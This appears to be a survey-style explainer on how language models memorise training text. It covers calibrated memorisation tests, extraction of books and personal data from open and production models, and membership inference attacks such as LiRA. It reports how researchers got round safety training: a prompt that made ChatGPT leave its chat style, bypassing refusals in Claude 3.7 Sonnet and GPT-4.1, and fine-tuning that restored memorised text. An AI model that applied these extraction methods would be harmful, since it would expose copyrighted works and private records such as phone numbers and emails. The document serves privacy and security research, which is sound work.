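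Anything that makes a model more likely to output text in general also raises the controls' scores, and therefore the threshold. For example, an older method searches for a short, machine-optimised prompt that makes a model produce a famous quotation. Cooper and colleagues used an adapted version to get Llama 2 13B to produce a well-known line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They then used it to get the model to produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training data ends. Success with the Gretzky line is therefore not enough to show that the model memorised it.

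The main experiment used OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The candidates were 5,000 Wikipedia passages from 2021 to 2023 that were in the training data, and the controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. Each prompt was the first 50 tokens of a passage.

| | 10-token suffixes | 50-token suffixes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Members reproduced exactly by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
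| False-positive floor, from the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability needed to pass at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 95% | 0.0009% |
| Members that pass, minus expected false positives | 1.06% | 2.64% |

With 10-token suffixes, the false-positive floor is about a quarter of the rate for members, so a study that tested only members would considerably overstate memorisation. With 50-token suffixes, the floor comes from a single control, which turned out to contain older text that was probably in the training data, so the true floor is probably even lower.

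The lower half of the table shows why longer passages give better evidence of memorisation, even though the model reproduces fewer of them. Many 10-token endings are easy to predict, so a candidate stands out from the controls only if the model is almost certain to generate it. Unseen 50-token endings are so hard to predict that a generation probability of even one in 100,000 suggests the model has memorised the candidate.

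The method depends on the quality of the controls. The team found that 12 of the 5,000 controls contained text from before the cutoff. These raised the threshold and hid real memorisation. Removing them lifted the estimate at the strictest setting from 0.44% to 3.06%. Poorly matched controls can cause the opposite error. If they are harder to predict than the candidates, the threshold will be too low and the test will flag too many candidates as memorised. A good match may not exist. For example, there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to compare with the old ones.

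As with a failed extraction, a score below the threshold does not show that a text was absent from the training data.

### Memorised but out of reach

Cooper and colleagues measured how much of a single book a model had memorised by comparing the book with a later one by the same author. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in its training data, and used his 2025 novel *The Secret of Secrets* as the control. They moved through each book in small steps, giving the model 50 tokens at a time and computing the probability of the next 50. After they removed quotations from older works, the highest probability in the new novel was below 10⁻²¹, so they used 10⁻²¹ as the threshold for memorisation.

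By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. The figure was 53.3% for *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% for Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, each with its own threshold. It was close to zero for Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*, which was also in the training data, so the test does not flag every book the model trained on.

Yet only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable verbatim within 100,000 queries per passage, with a 95% chance of success. Allowing up to five token edits raised this to 18.7%. The gap arises because the generation probability is a product of 50 numbers:

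| Average probability per token | Probability of 50 tokens | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 38% | about 10⁻²¹ | about 3 × 10²¹ |
| 60% | about 8 × 10⁻¹² | about 370 billion |
| 81% | about 3 × 10⁻⁵ | about 100,000 |

The averages here are geometric means. At an average probability of 60% per token, the model predicts a passage far better than it predicts anything in Brown's new novel, which is good evidence of memorisation. But an adversary would need hundreds of billions of tries to generate the whole passage. At the threshold itself, an adversary sending 1,000 queries a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a passage extractably memorised only if it passes the matched comparison and someone could generate it within a realistic number of queries.

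An adversary could recover more than the 12.3% by using a search method other than random sampling. A method that keeps many partial continuations and extends the most promising ones recovered passages covering 1.8% of the book that random sampling would not have reached in 100,000 tries. It used about as much computation as 20 samples. However, every test supplied the 50 tokens that come before the passage in the book, which an adversary without the book would not have.

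The 68.5% figure has a weaker statistical basis than the Wikipedia results. It depends on a single control book, and the rank argument doesn't apply because overlapping passages from one book are not independent samples from a larger population. But the result isn't very sensitive to the threshold, since raising it 100,000-fold still leaves 55.6% of the book above it.

The 12.3% figure is more relevant to the risk that a user will get the text out of a model, and the 68.5% figure to how much information about the book the weights hold. Most of the passages behind the 68.5% would not meet Cooper and Grimmelmann's narrower definition, though, unless someone could reconstruct them in another way.

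### Text the model never saw word for word

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, raise an objection to using completions as evidence of memorisation. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then looked for training documents whose first 25 tokens led the model to produce the next 25 exactly. They deleted every exact copy of those 50-token sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences.

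A completion still suggests that the text, or a close variant of it, was in the training data. When the team took a random selection of the sequences that the model could still complete after their deletion, they found near-duplicates of every one in the data. They also tried a stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target. The model could then complete about 1% of the sequences, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the exact-deletion experiment on an OLMo model and found that many of the sequences it could still complete were software licences and other boilerplate, which tends to circulate in slightly different versions.

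Cooper and colleagues reply that a near-duplicate counts as a member of the training set, so a model that completes such a text has memorised it. They add that one extraction method's failure does not undermine claims based on a calibrated comparison. Their reply is convincing on whether the model memorised the text, and the evidence from Liu and colleagues supports it. Liu and colleagues report no case in which a model composed a long passage independently, and they mainly criticise defining membership by exact overlap.

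The objection is stronger when the question is which document the model learned from. A model could learn a newspaper paragraph from blogs that quoted it with small changes, without training on the newspaper's own page. A verbatim completion would then be evidence that the model had memorised the paragraph, but it would not show that the developer had copied the newspaper's website.

A developer who searches the training data for a text and finds no exact match can't use that as proof that the model never learned the text. Liu and colleagues took recent texts that the models were very unlikely to have seen and made up to 2,000 altered copies of each, for example by replacing many of the tokens at random. None of the copies shared a long run of tokens with the original. After a little fine-tuning on such copies, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete one of the originals word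 for word.

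## Extracting training text from open and production models

The testers in the Dan Brown experiment had a copy of the book, but someone attacking a deployed model often has no copy of its training data. The attacker therefore usually has the model generate a lot of text, ranks the output by how likely it is to be memorised, and checks the top candidates against another source.

### Generating, ranking and checking

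An adversary who will accept any training text can sample from the model with almost any prompt. One who wants a particular document can supply its opening words and sample many continuations. Most of the output in either case is not memorised, so the adversary needs a way to rank it. A high probability under the model is one sign of memorisation, but models also give high probabilities to dull text, such as one word repeated many times. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues therefore compared each text's probability with its size after ordinary file compression, which shrinks repetitive text to almost nothing.

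When an attacker already has the opening words of a training passage, elaborate methods of ranking possible endings seem to add little over ranking them by probability alone. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* tested this on a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of 1,000 training passages and generated 20 possible endings for each. The most probable ending was exactly right for 39% to 51% of the passages, depending on the sampling method. Most of the more elaborate scores did about as well, and two did worse.

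An adversary can check a candidate public text by searching the web for it, and a candidate password by trying it. Providers of production models keep their training data secret, so researchers who study these models usually look for matches with large public collections of web text, and count only matches too long to be a coincidence.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Carlini's team used this approach on GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). They generated hundreds of thousands of samples, picked 1,800 to check, and confirmed that 604 came from the training data. Some contained the names, phone numbers and email addresses of real people. GPT-2 had no safety training and continued any text it was given.

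In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used existing techniques to recover gigabytes of training data from models such as Pythia, GPT-Neo and LLaMA. These techniques recover very little from a chatbot because it tends to answer a prompt instead of continuing it. For ChatGPT, the team found a kind of prompt that made it drift out of its chat style. Much of the output was nonsense, but a small fraction was training text, which appeared at 150 times the normal rate. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest slightly over 4,000 characters, counting only exact matches of at least 50 tokens.

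A. Feder Cooper, a member of the team, describes this in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) as the first large-scale extraction from a production model with safety training. Anyone who had tested ChatGPT only in normal use would have concluded that it had memorised very little. Its safety training changed how it responded to prompts but left the memorised text in the weights.

The 2025 version of the work, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* by Nasr, Rando and colleagues, adds another extraction method. The team fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service, which undid enough of the model's chat training that it reproduced parts of *New York Times* articles.

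### Two hundred books in open models

None of these studies measured how much of any one work a model had memorised. The average share memorised across random passages is usually low. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, has memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. Cooper and colleagues argue that such averages obscure a few books that a model has stored almost whole. They examined 200 Books3 titles one at a time in 14 open-weight models.

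The team picked 100 of the books at random. The other 100 included works by authors who were suing Meta, as well as some very popular and some obscure titles. As in the Dan Brown experiment, the team moved through each book in small steps, testing 50 tokens at a time. They counted a completion as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. A book's coverage is the share of its text within extracted completions.

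The 0.1% threshold was very cautious. In a novel published after Llama 3.1's training data ends, every passage had a probability below one in a quadrillion, except the copyright notice and some popular quotations. The team also tested Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. In Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, Phi 4 could complete only passages Coates had quoted from elsewhere, such as lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

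Most of the models had memorised almost nothing of most of the books. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, coverage was below 2% for most titles. For the first *Harry Potter* novel, however, it was about 96%, and 43% of the book lay within completions that the model would produce at least half the time. Coverage of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta, was below 0.4% at every threshold the team reported, although the book was in the same training data.

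Models of similar size can also memorise very different amounts of the same book. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% in Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% in DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model. Among Llama models of similar size, newer versions had typically memorised more than older ones. Developers' choices about data and training therefore greatly affect memorisation, though the experiments do not show which choices are responsible.

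Longer prompts can also extract more memorised text. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts but nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. An adversary who already has several pages of a book can sometimes extract far more of the rest than the usual test suggests.

The *Harry Potter* extraction described earlier got the book out in one piece, which high coverage alone does not guarantee. After the opening words, the team used the model's own output as the prompt for each new stretch of 50 tokens. They intervened only when the model stopped at the end of a chapter, by supplying the next chapter heading. The output scored 0.992 for similarity to the 304-page book, where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting.

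Cooper and colleagues call this an extreme case. Ma, Domingo and colleagues, in *Memorization* (2025), similarly got a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to reproduce *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from the book's first 500 tokens. They extracted large parts of several other books only piece by piece, and found that popular books were easier to extract.

### Four production models

The open models in the 200-book study had no chat training and no output filters. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could also extract long stretches of a book from commercial systems that have both. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 on 13 books, 11 of them in copyright. They chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised.

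The team gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain request. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the team had to get round the safeguards first. The results for the first *Harry Potter* novel were:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest stretch (words) | Cost of the continuation requests |
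|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The share recovered, which the team call near-verbatim recall, is a strict measure. It counts only words that the model reproduced in the right order and in nearly exact stretches of at least 100 words.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, the last two of which are out of copyright in the United States. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% or less. A small share of a long book can still be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 reproduced is about 3,700 words. The team extracted nothing from any of the models for *The Duchess War*, one of the 13 books, or for a control novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data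 ends.

GPT-4.1's 4.0% result reflects its refusals more than its memorisation. It reproduced much of the first chapter and then refused to continue, but the team recovered more text when they restarted from later chapters. For *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote scenes with the right characters and events, but none of the text counted as extracted.

Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the table to rank the models, because they tuned the settings separately for each one and mostly report the best single run. Changing two sampling settings on Gemini 2.5 Pro considerably changed the amount of text recovered. Runs on Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cost more than $100, which limited how many books they could test. Providers also change their systems, so other researchers may not be able to repeat the work. The results show that long extraction was possible on each system, and they set a loose lower limit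 on how much of each book it had memorised.

The team told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI about the results on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before making them public. All except xAI acknowledged the report. By 29 November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface. On 9 December, when the waiting period ended, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

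All four models are well over a year old, and there seems to be no comparable published test of their replacements. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what a user could extract today. Newer models may have memorised less, or they may only be better at refusing.

### When fine-tuning brings text back

Several providers let customers fine-tune a production model on their own data. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full scenes, as a writing tool might. When given summaries of books left out of the fine-tuning data, the models reproduced passages from some of those books word for word, the longest more than 460 words. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels also reproduced passages by other authors, which the models must have memorised before fine-tuning.

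Liu's team reports a much larger headline figure, saying that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper, who worked on both of the book studies above, accepts in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) that the long passages are genuine but argues that the headline figure is invalid. To calculate it, Liu's team generated 100 outputs for every excerpt and counted a word of the book as reproduced if any output matched a run of at least five words around it. Extraction researchers usually require a match of about 37 words, because a capable model will often produce a short phrase like "two cups on the table" by chance.

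Another problem is that a model could rebuild a short phrase from words in the prompt's summary, which was about half the length of the excerpt and named the characters and events in their original order. The team discounted any run of five words that also appeared in the prompt, but this does not exclude phrases the model assembled from scattered words.

As a check, Cooper proposes running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training data ends. Liu and colleagues instead compared output written for one book with the text of an unrelated book, and found an average coverage of 11.1%. This gives an idea of how often short phrases match by chance, but it cannot show how much the summaries revealed, because they described a different book.

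A breakdown by length in Liu and colleagues' own paper largely supports Cooper. For models fine-tuned on Murakami and tested on other authors' books, average coverage was 48.5%, but 77% of the covered words came from matches of five to nine words. Matches of at least 50 words accounted for only 5.6% of the covered words, or roughly 3% of a typical book. There were large exceptions, such as GPT-4o on Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, where matches longer than 50 words covered 68.9% of the book.

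Cost also limits what an ordinary user could do with the method. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o experiments alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 a book, and a user would need a copy of the original to put the fragments in a usable order.

The experiment is more informative about chat training, because Meta released Llama 3.1 405B both with and without it and Liu and colleagues could test both versions. Before chat training, the model produced verbatim passages of up to 2,680 words. Afterwards, coverage dropped to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it again to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The coverage figures have the weaknesses that Cooper describes, but the rise after fine-tuning fits what Nasr's team found with ChatGPT. A provider that relies on refusals to stop a model from revealing memorised text also has to consider what happens when customers fine-tune it.

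### Private records and models that fill gaps

Models also memorise text during fine-tuning, and the Hubble experiments suggested that they are most likely to retain text seen late in training. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, measured how much personal data an adversary could recover after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned several models on 10,000 Enron emails for five passes and looked for email addresses and phone numbers.

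Two of the models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, were diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens in any order over a series of steps. They can therefore use the text after a gap as well as the text before it.

This ability matters if the adversary has a redacted copy of the training data. For example, a court might order a company to release its emails with the personal details blacked out, and the adversary could ask the model to fill the gaps. After fine-tuning, LLaDA filled in 40.5% of the hidden email addresses and 28.9% of the phone numbers exactly, while Dream filled in 10.8% and 35.8%. Before fine-tuning, neither model got more than 2.1% of the addresses or 0.3% of the phone numbers right.

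Wang and Asokan also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an ordinary model of similar size, on the same emails. They compared how many email addresses each model gave up:

| What the adversary does | Llama 2 7B | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompts with the text before the address and takes one answer | 35.9% | 16.3% | 2.9% |
| Samples 16 answers and uses the text after the address to choose | 49.9% | 23.4% | 4.7% |
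| Has the model fill the gap using the text on both sides | not possible | 40.5% | 10.8% |

With a standard prompt, the diffusion models look much safer than Llama 2. Asking LLaDA to fill gaps in text removes most of the difference, although Llama 2 still leaked the most addresses when the adversary could sample outputs and choose among them. A developer who tested a diffusion model only with standard prompts would underestimate the risk.

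The email figures may overstate memorisation. Many company addresses follow a pattern based on the person's name, and a fine-tuned model could learn the pattern and apply it to a name elsewhere in the message. The comparison with the untuned models does not rule this out, because those models could not have learned Enron's pattern from the fine-tuning data. Phone numbers are harder to guess this way, so the jump from 0.3% or less to about 30% is better evidence that the models had memorised specific records.

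Inexact answers can also be useful to an attacker, who could try the possible corrections one by one. LLaDA's extraction rate for phone numbers rises from 28.9% to 41.3% when up to two wrong tokens are allowed.

Diffusion models can also reconstruct a prompt from its response. Wang and Asokan fine-tuned LLaDA and Dream on pairs of prompts and responses, then showed them only the responses. LLaDA reproduced 3.4% of the prompts exactly, and Dream reproduced 1.8%. If a company fine-tuned such a model on its customers' conversations, someone who had a response could sometimes recover the customer's private prompt.

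Further training did not reliably remove the data. After the Enron training was followed by general instruction training, LLaDA leaked fewer email addresses but about as many phone numbers as before. It also leaked less when it generated text by filling in many tokens at each step, which is also faster.

These experiments show what can happen after a model has been trained several times on a small set of private records. They could not measure how much personal data LLaDA or Dream memorised in pretraining, because the models' developers have not published the pretraining data.

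### Why a book is easier to extract than a secret

The most impressive extractions are of famous books, which are easy to extract for several reasons. Reviews, quotations and pirated copies spread passages from a popular novel across the web, so they appear many times in the training data. The adversary knows how the book begins and can buy a copy to check the output. Each correct page also adds context for generating the next, as the longer prompts did for *Beloved*. A few mistakes hardly matter, since a novel with one wrong word in a hundred is still readable.

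A password or access key that appeared once on an obscure web page is harder to extract. Training on it once leaves only a weak trace in the model's weights. The adversary may not know that the secret exists, let alone which words came before it. The extracted string also has to be exactly right, although an adversary who is only a character or two off can try the alternatives.

It is hard to say how often a model reproduces text that appeared only once in its training data. In the GPT-Neo experiment described earlier, each of the 1,000 passages appeared once, and the best method recovered about half of them. But those passages came from a data extraction contest, so the rate does not carry over to ordinary text. Researchers also often count the documents that contain a string, not its total occurrences, so a phone number repeated 50 times on a single page counts as appearing once.

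The risk to any one person whose phone number appears on one web page is therefore probably small, but a model is much more likely to leak somebody's number, because an adversary who does not care whose data comes out can search for the numbers that are easiest to extract. If a training set contained 100 million such numbers and only one in 100,000 was recoverable, the model would still expose 1,000 people.

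The harm from a successful extraction also depends on the text extracted. Anyone who wants *Harry Potter* can buy it for far less than the $120 the Claude run cost, but a private phone number or a working password may not be available anywhere else.

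## Finding out whether a record was in the training data

An adversary who already has a record may still learn something from knowing that a developer trained on it. In the earlier example of a hospital model trained only on patients with one disease, an insurer that has an applicant's age, weight and blood results could learn the diagnosis by testing whether the hospital used them. This attack is called membership inference. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) adapted it from earlier attacks on pooled medical statistics.

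Membership inference concerns only the extra risk a person faces when a developer trains a model on their record. This risk is separate from what a model reveals about people in general. If a model has learned that a certain gene raises the risk of a disease, anyone can use it to estimate a carrier's risk, whether or not that carrier's record was in the training data. No developer of a useful model can prevent that.

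### Loss thresholds and shadow models

Training lowers the loss on the training data, so the simplest attack flags every record whose loss is below a fixed threshold. Many records, though, have a low loss just because they are easy to predict. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested this attack on an image classifier that they had trained on half of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. On equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack was right 60% of the time. But of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack ranks as the most likely members, only 48% were members. A high loss was more informative, since every image in the 1% with the highest loss was a non-member.

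An adversary can do better by training models of their own and studying how they treat records they have seen. Shokri's team call these shadow models, and their attack has four steps:

1. Gather or invent records that resemble the target's training data, and train several shadow models on different samples of them.
2. Query each shadow model with records it trained on and records it did not, and label the outputs "in" or "out".
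3. Train a classifier to tell the "in" outputs from the "out" outputs.
4. Query the target model with the record in question and pass its output to the classifier.

A test of the attack used a model that a Google service had trained on 10,000 Texas hospital stays to predict each patient's main procedure. The service disclosed nothing about the model's design. Half the records tested had been in the training data and half had not. Of the records the attack flagged as training data, more than 70% were flagged correctly for half of the 100 procedures, and more than 85% for over 20 of them. The adversary supplied the diagnosis as part of each record, so the model leaked whether a record was in its training data but did not reveal a new diagnosis.

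Leakage was worst in models that did much better on their training data than on new data. A Google model of shopping habits classified 99.9% of its training records correctly but only 65.6% of new ones, and the attack's median precision against it was 94%.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

According to *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), a simple loss threshold comes surprisingly close to the accuracy of Shokri's attack. Neither method allows for how easy an individual record is. Carlini and colleagues designed the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, to do so:

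1. Train many shadow models on random samples of similar data, arranged so that half of the models train on the record in question and half do not.
2. Take the probability p that each shadow model gives to the record's correct label, and convert it to φ = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The conversion spreads out values that crowd together near 0 and 1, so that they roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Calculate the mean and variance of φ for the models that trained on the record (μ_in and σ²_in) and for those that did not (μ_out and σ²_out).
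4. Query the target model and calculate its φ in the same way.
5. Divide the height of the "in" curve at that value by the height of the "out" curve:

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) ÷ N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

Here N is the normal distribution, the standard bell curve. The adversary flags the record if Λ is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose φ averages 4 in shadow models that trained on a patient's record and 1 in those that did not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the target's φ is 3.5 (a probability of 97%), then Λ is about 20, so this result is 20 times as likely if the target trained on the record. For an easier record, the two averages might be 6 and 5.9. If the target's φ is then 6 (a probability of 99.8%), Λ is only about 1.005. A loss threshold would flag the easier record first, although its low loss is almost no evidence of membership.

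By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test identifies more training-data members at a given false-positive rate than one based on the likelihood ratio. LiRA falls short of this optimal test because it reduces the model to one number and assumes that bell curves fit that number's distribution.

Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models in most of their experiments. They reused the same models for every record, and each model took about six minutes to train on CIFAR-10. In a version that needs less computation, the adversary trains shadow models only on data that excludes the record, then checks whether the target model is unusually confident on the record compared with those models. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this version identified at most 20% fewer members than the full attack.

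*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio of a model's loss on new data to its loss on training data, so a developer may be able to estimate the risk without running the attack.

### Why the false-positive rate has to be low

Average accuracy can hide the attacks that matter most. Carlini and colleagues compare an attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty, and guesses at random on everyone else, with one that is right 50.05% of the time on any user. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but only the attack that is certain about a few people is a threat to anyone. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. Their results for CIFAR-10 show how much the choice matters:

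| Attack | Average accuracy | Members caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

Long and colleagues' attack has the lowest average accuracy because it makes confident guesses only about unusual records. But it identifies far more members at a 0.1% false-positive rate than the two attacks listed above it.

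Low false-positive rates matter even more when members are rare, as they usually are outside the laboratory. Suppose 1% of 100,000 candidates are members and the attack catches 10% of them, or 100 people:

| False-positive rate | Non-members wrongly flagged | Share of accusations that are right |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 50% |

An insurer using the attack at a 1% false-positive rate would be wrong about ten of every eleven applicants it flagged.

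Many studies instead report the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The AUC equals the chance that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1. More than half of a typical attack's AUC comes from false-positive rates above 50%, where no adversary would want to operate, so an attack can have a respectable AUC and still be useless in practice.

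### Strong attacks on language models

To run LiRA on a language model, the adversary has to pretrain many similar models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) pretrained more than 4,000 GPT-2-type models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. In their main experiment, each model trained on its text once, with 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on over 20 billion tokens.

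LiRA beat random guessing at every model size, but its highest AUC was only 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The lowest was 0.547, for a model with 489 million, and the largest model scored 0.553. Going from 128 to 256 shadow models improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so adding more would hardly have helped.

Repeating the training data made the attack stronger. Halving the training data of a 44-million-parameter model and going through it twice raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC reached 0.797 after ten passes. Larger models also leaked more when the amount of training data stayed fixed.

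Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA most strongly identified as members of the 140-million-parameter model's training data, 713 were members. But half of all the candidates were members. If only 1% had been, about 2% of the texts identified at the same threshold would have been members. None of the 713 texts was practical to extract, as even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of success. A membership test can therefore identify a training text that the model is very unlikely to reproduce.

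LiRA may miss some of the leakage in text because it reduces a whole passage to one score. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (Rossi, Aerni and colleagues, 2025) also models how the losses of different tokens rise and fall together. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, this uncovered up to 87.5 times more memorisation. The tests used fine-tuned language models and a small model trained from scratch, so it is unclear how much the change would add to Hayes and colleagues' results.

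### Cheaper attacks and misleading benchmarks

Most published attacks on language models avoid shadow models. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes the main ones. Some use the file-compression comparison described earlier. Another, Min-K%, averages the probabilities of only the least likely tokens, on the theory that text outside the training data will contain more very unlikely tokens.

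Several of these attacks seemed to work well, with AUCs of around 0.8, but the tests were flawed. A popular benchmark, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. The newer articles mention different events and use different words, so an attack could score well just by telling old text from new. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) cites a classifier that only counted words and never queried a language model. It identified 94.7% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate, far more than the best published attack on the benchmark.

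Wang's team built a fairer test using models whose developers had published the order of the training data and copies saved during training. Because the developers had shuffled the data, text used for training before a copy was saved differed only by chance from text used afterwards. On Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, six published attacks had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, which is no better than guessing.

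These failures could mean that the attacks are weak or that training on a text once leaves little trace in the model. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured both by repeating the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining with added documents. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents for source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. Ai2's released model had trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions, so it showed how the model would have turned out without them, which no real adversary could know.

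For documents inserted once, attacks that used only the target model had AUCs within 0.07 of 0.5, which is chance level. Comparing the target with Ai2's model raised the AUC to 0.767, but the attack still identified only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, or 8.8% with a refined score. Setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised these figures to 16.5% and 31.4%. A single insertion leaves a trace, but it is usually smaller than the ordinary variation between documents. Research papers inserted several times were much easier to identify, and the attack began to identify most of them somewhere between four and eight copies.

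### Fine-tuned models leak more

A developer who fine-tunes a model usually goes through a small dataset several times, and the adversary can often download the original model for comparison. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that exploits both facts and requires no model training. It uses only the positions where the fine-tuned model's most probable token is wrong. If the text was in the fine-tuning data, the correct token's probability has often still risen at these positions. The score is the total rise in the correct tokens' log-probabilities relative to the original model, divided by the total fall.

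On a GPT-2 model fine-tuned for three passes on Wikipedia text, the attack identified 66.3% of training records at a 1% false-positive rate and 14.0% at 0.1%. The best earlier attack identified 17.5% and 1.8% at the same rates.

The method of fine-tuning made a large difference. LoRA, a common way to save computing power, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. On news articles, the attack caught these shares of members at a 1% false-positive rate:

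| Model | All weights fine-tuned | LoRA |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 99.0% | 17.6% |

A hospital that fine-tunes all of a model's weights on patient records therefore exposes its patients far more than the pretraining results suggest. Fine-tuning with LoRA reduces this exposure, but less for larger models. The attacker needs the model's token probabilities, which the hospital could withhold.

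### Using only text, or only the tokeniser

Many commercial services return text without probabilities. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, test whether a text was in the training data using only the text a model generates. They give the model the opening of the text, sample many continuations, and measure how much of the true ending appears in each one as matching runs of words. They then combine the scores, for example by taking the highest. More samples tend to make the attack more accurate.

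Other text-only attacks try to recover the missing probabilities. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) estimates them for each word. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) describes an earlier attack, PETAL, which infers them from how close in meaning the model's words are to the record's actual words.

On WikiMIA, Hallinan and colleagues' attack had an AUC of up to 0.64 against GPT-3.5, compared with 0.55 for a rival attack that questions the model about paraphrases. They use WikiMIA because OpenAI does not disclose its training data, but they acknowledge the benchmark's date problem, which makes the 0.64 weak evidence of leakage. They also found GPT-4o harder to attack than older models and suggest that privacy protections are improving, though GPT-4o may just be less likely to continue a text word for word.

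The tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, is a more unusual target. Developers build its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring strings in a large body of text, so a strange token suggests that its string appeared many times in that text. One OpenAI vocabulary includes a Reddit username. Companies often publish their tokenisers so that customers can check their bills.

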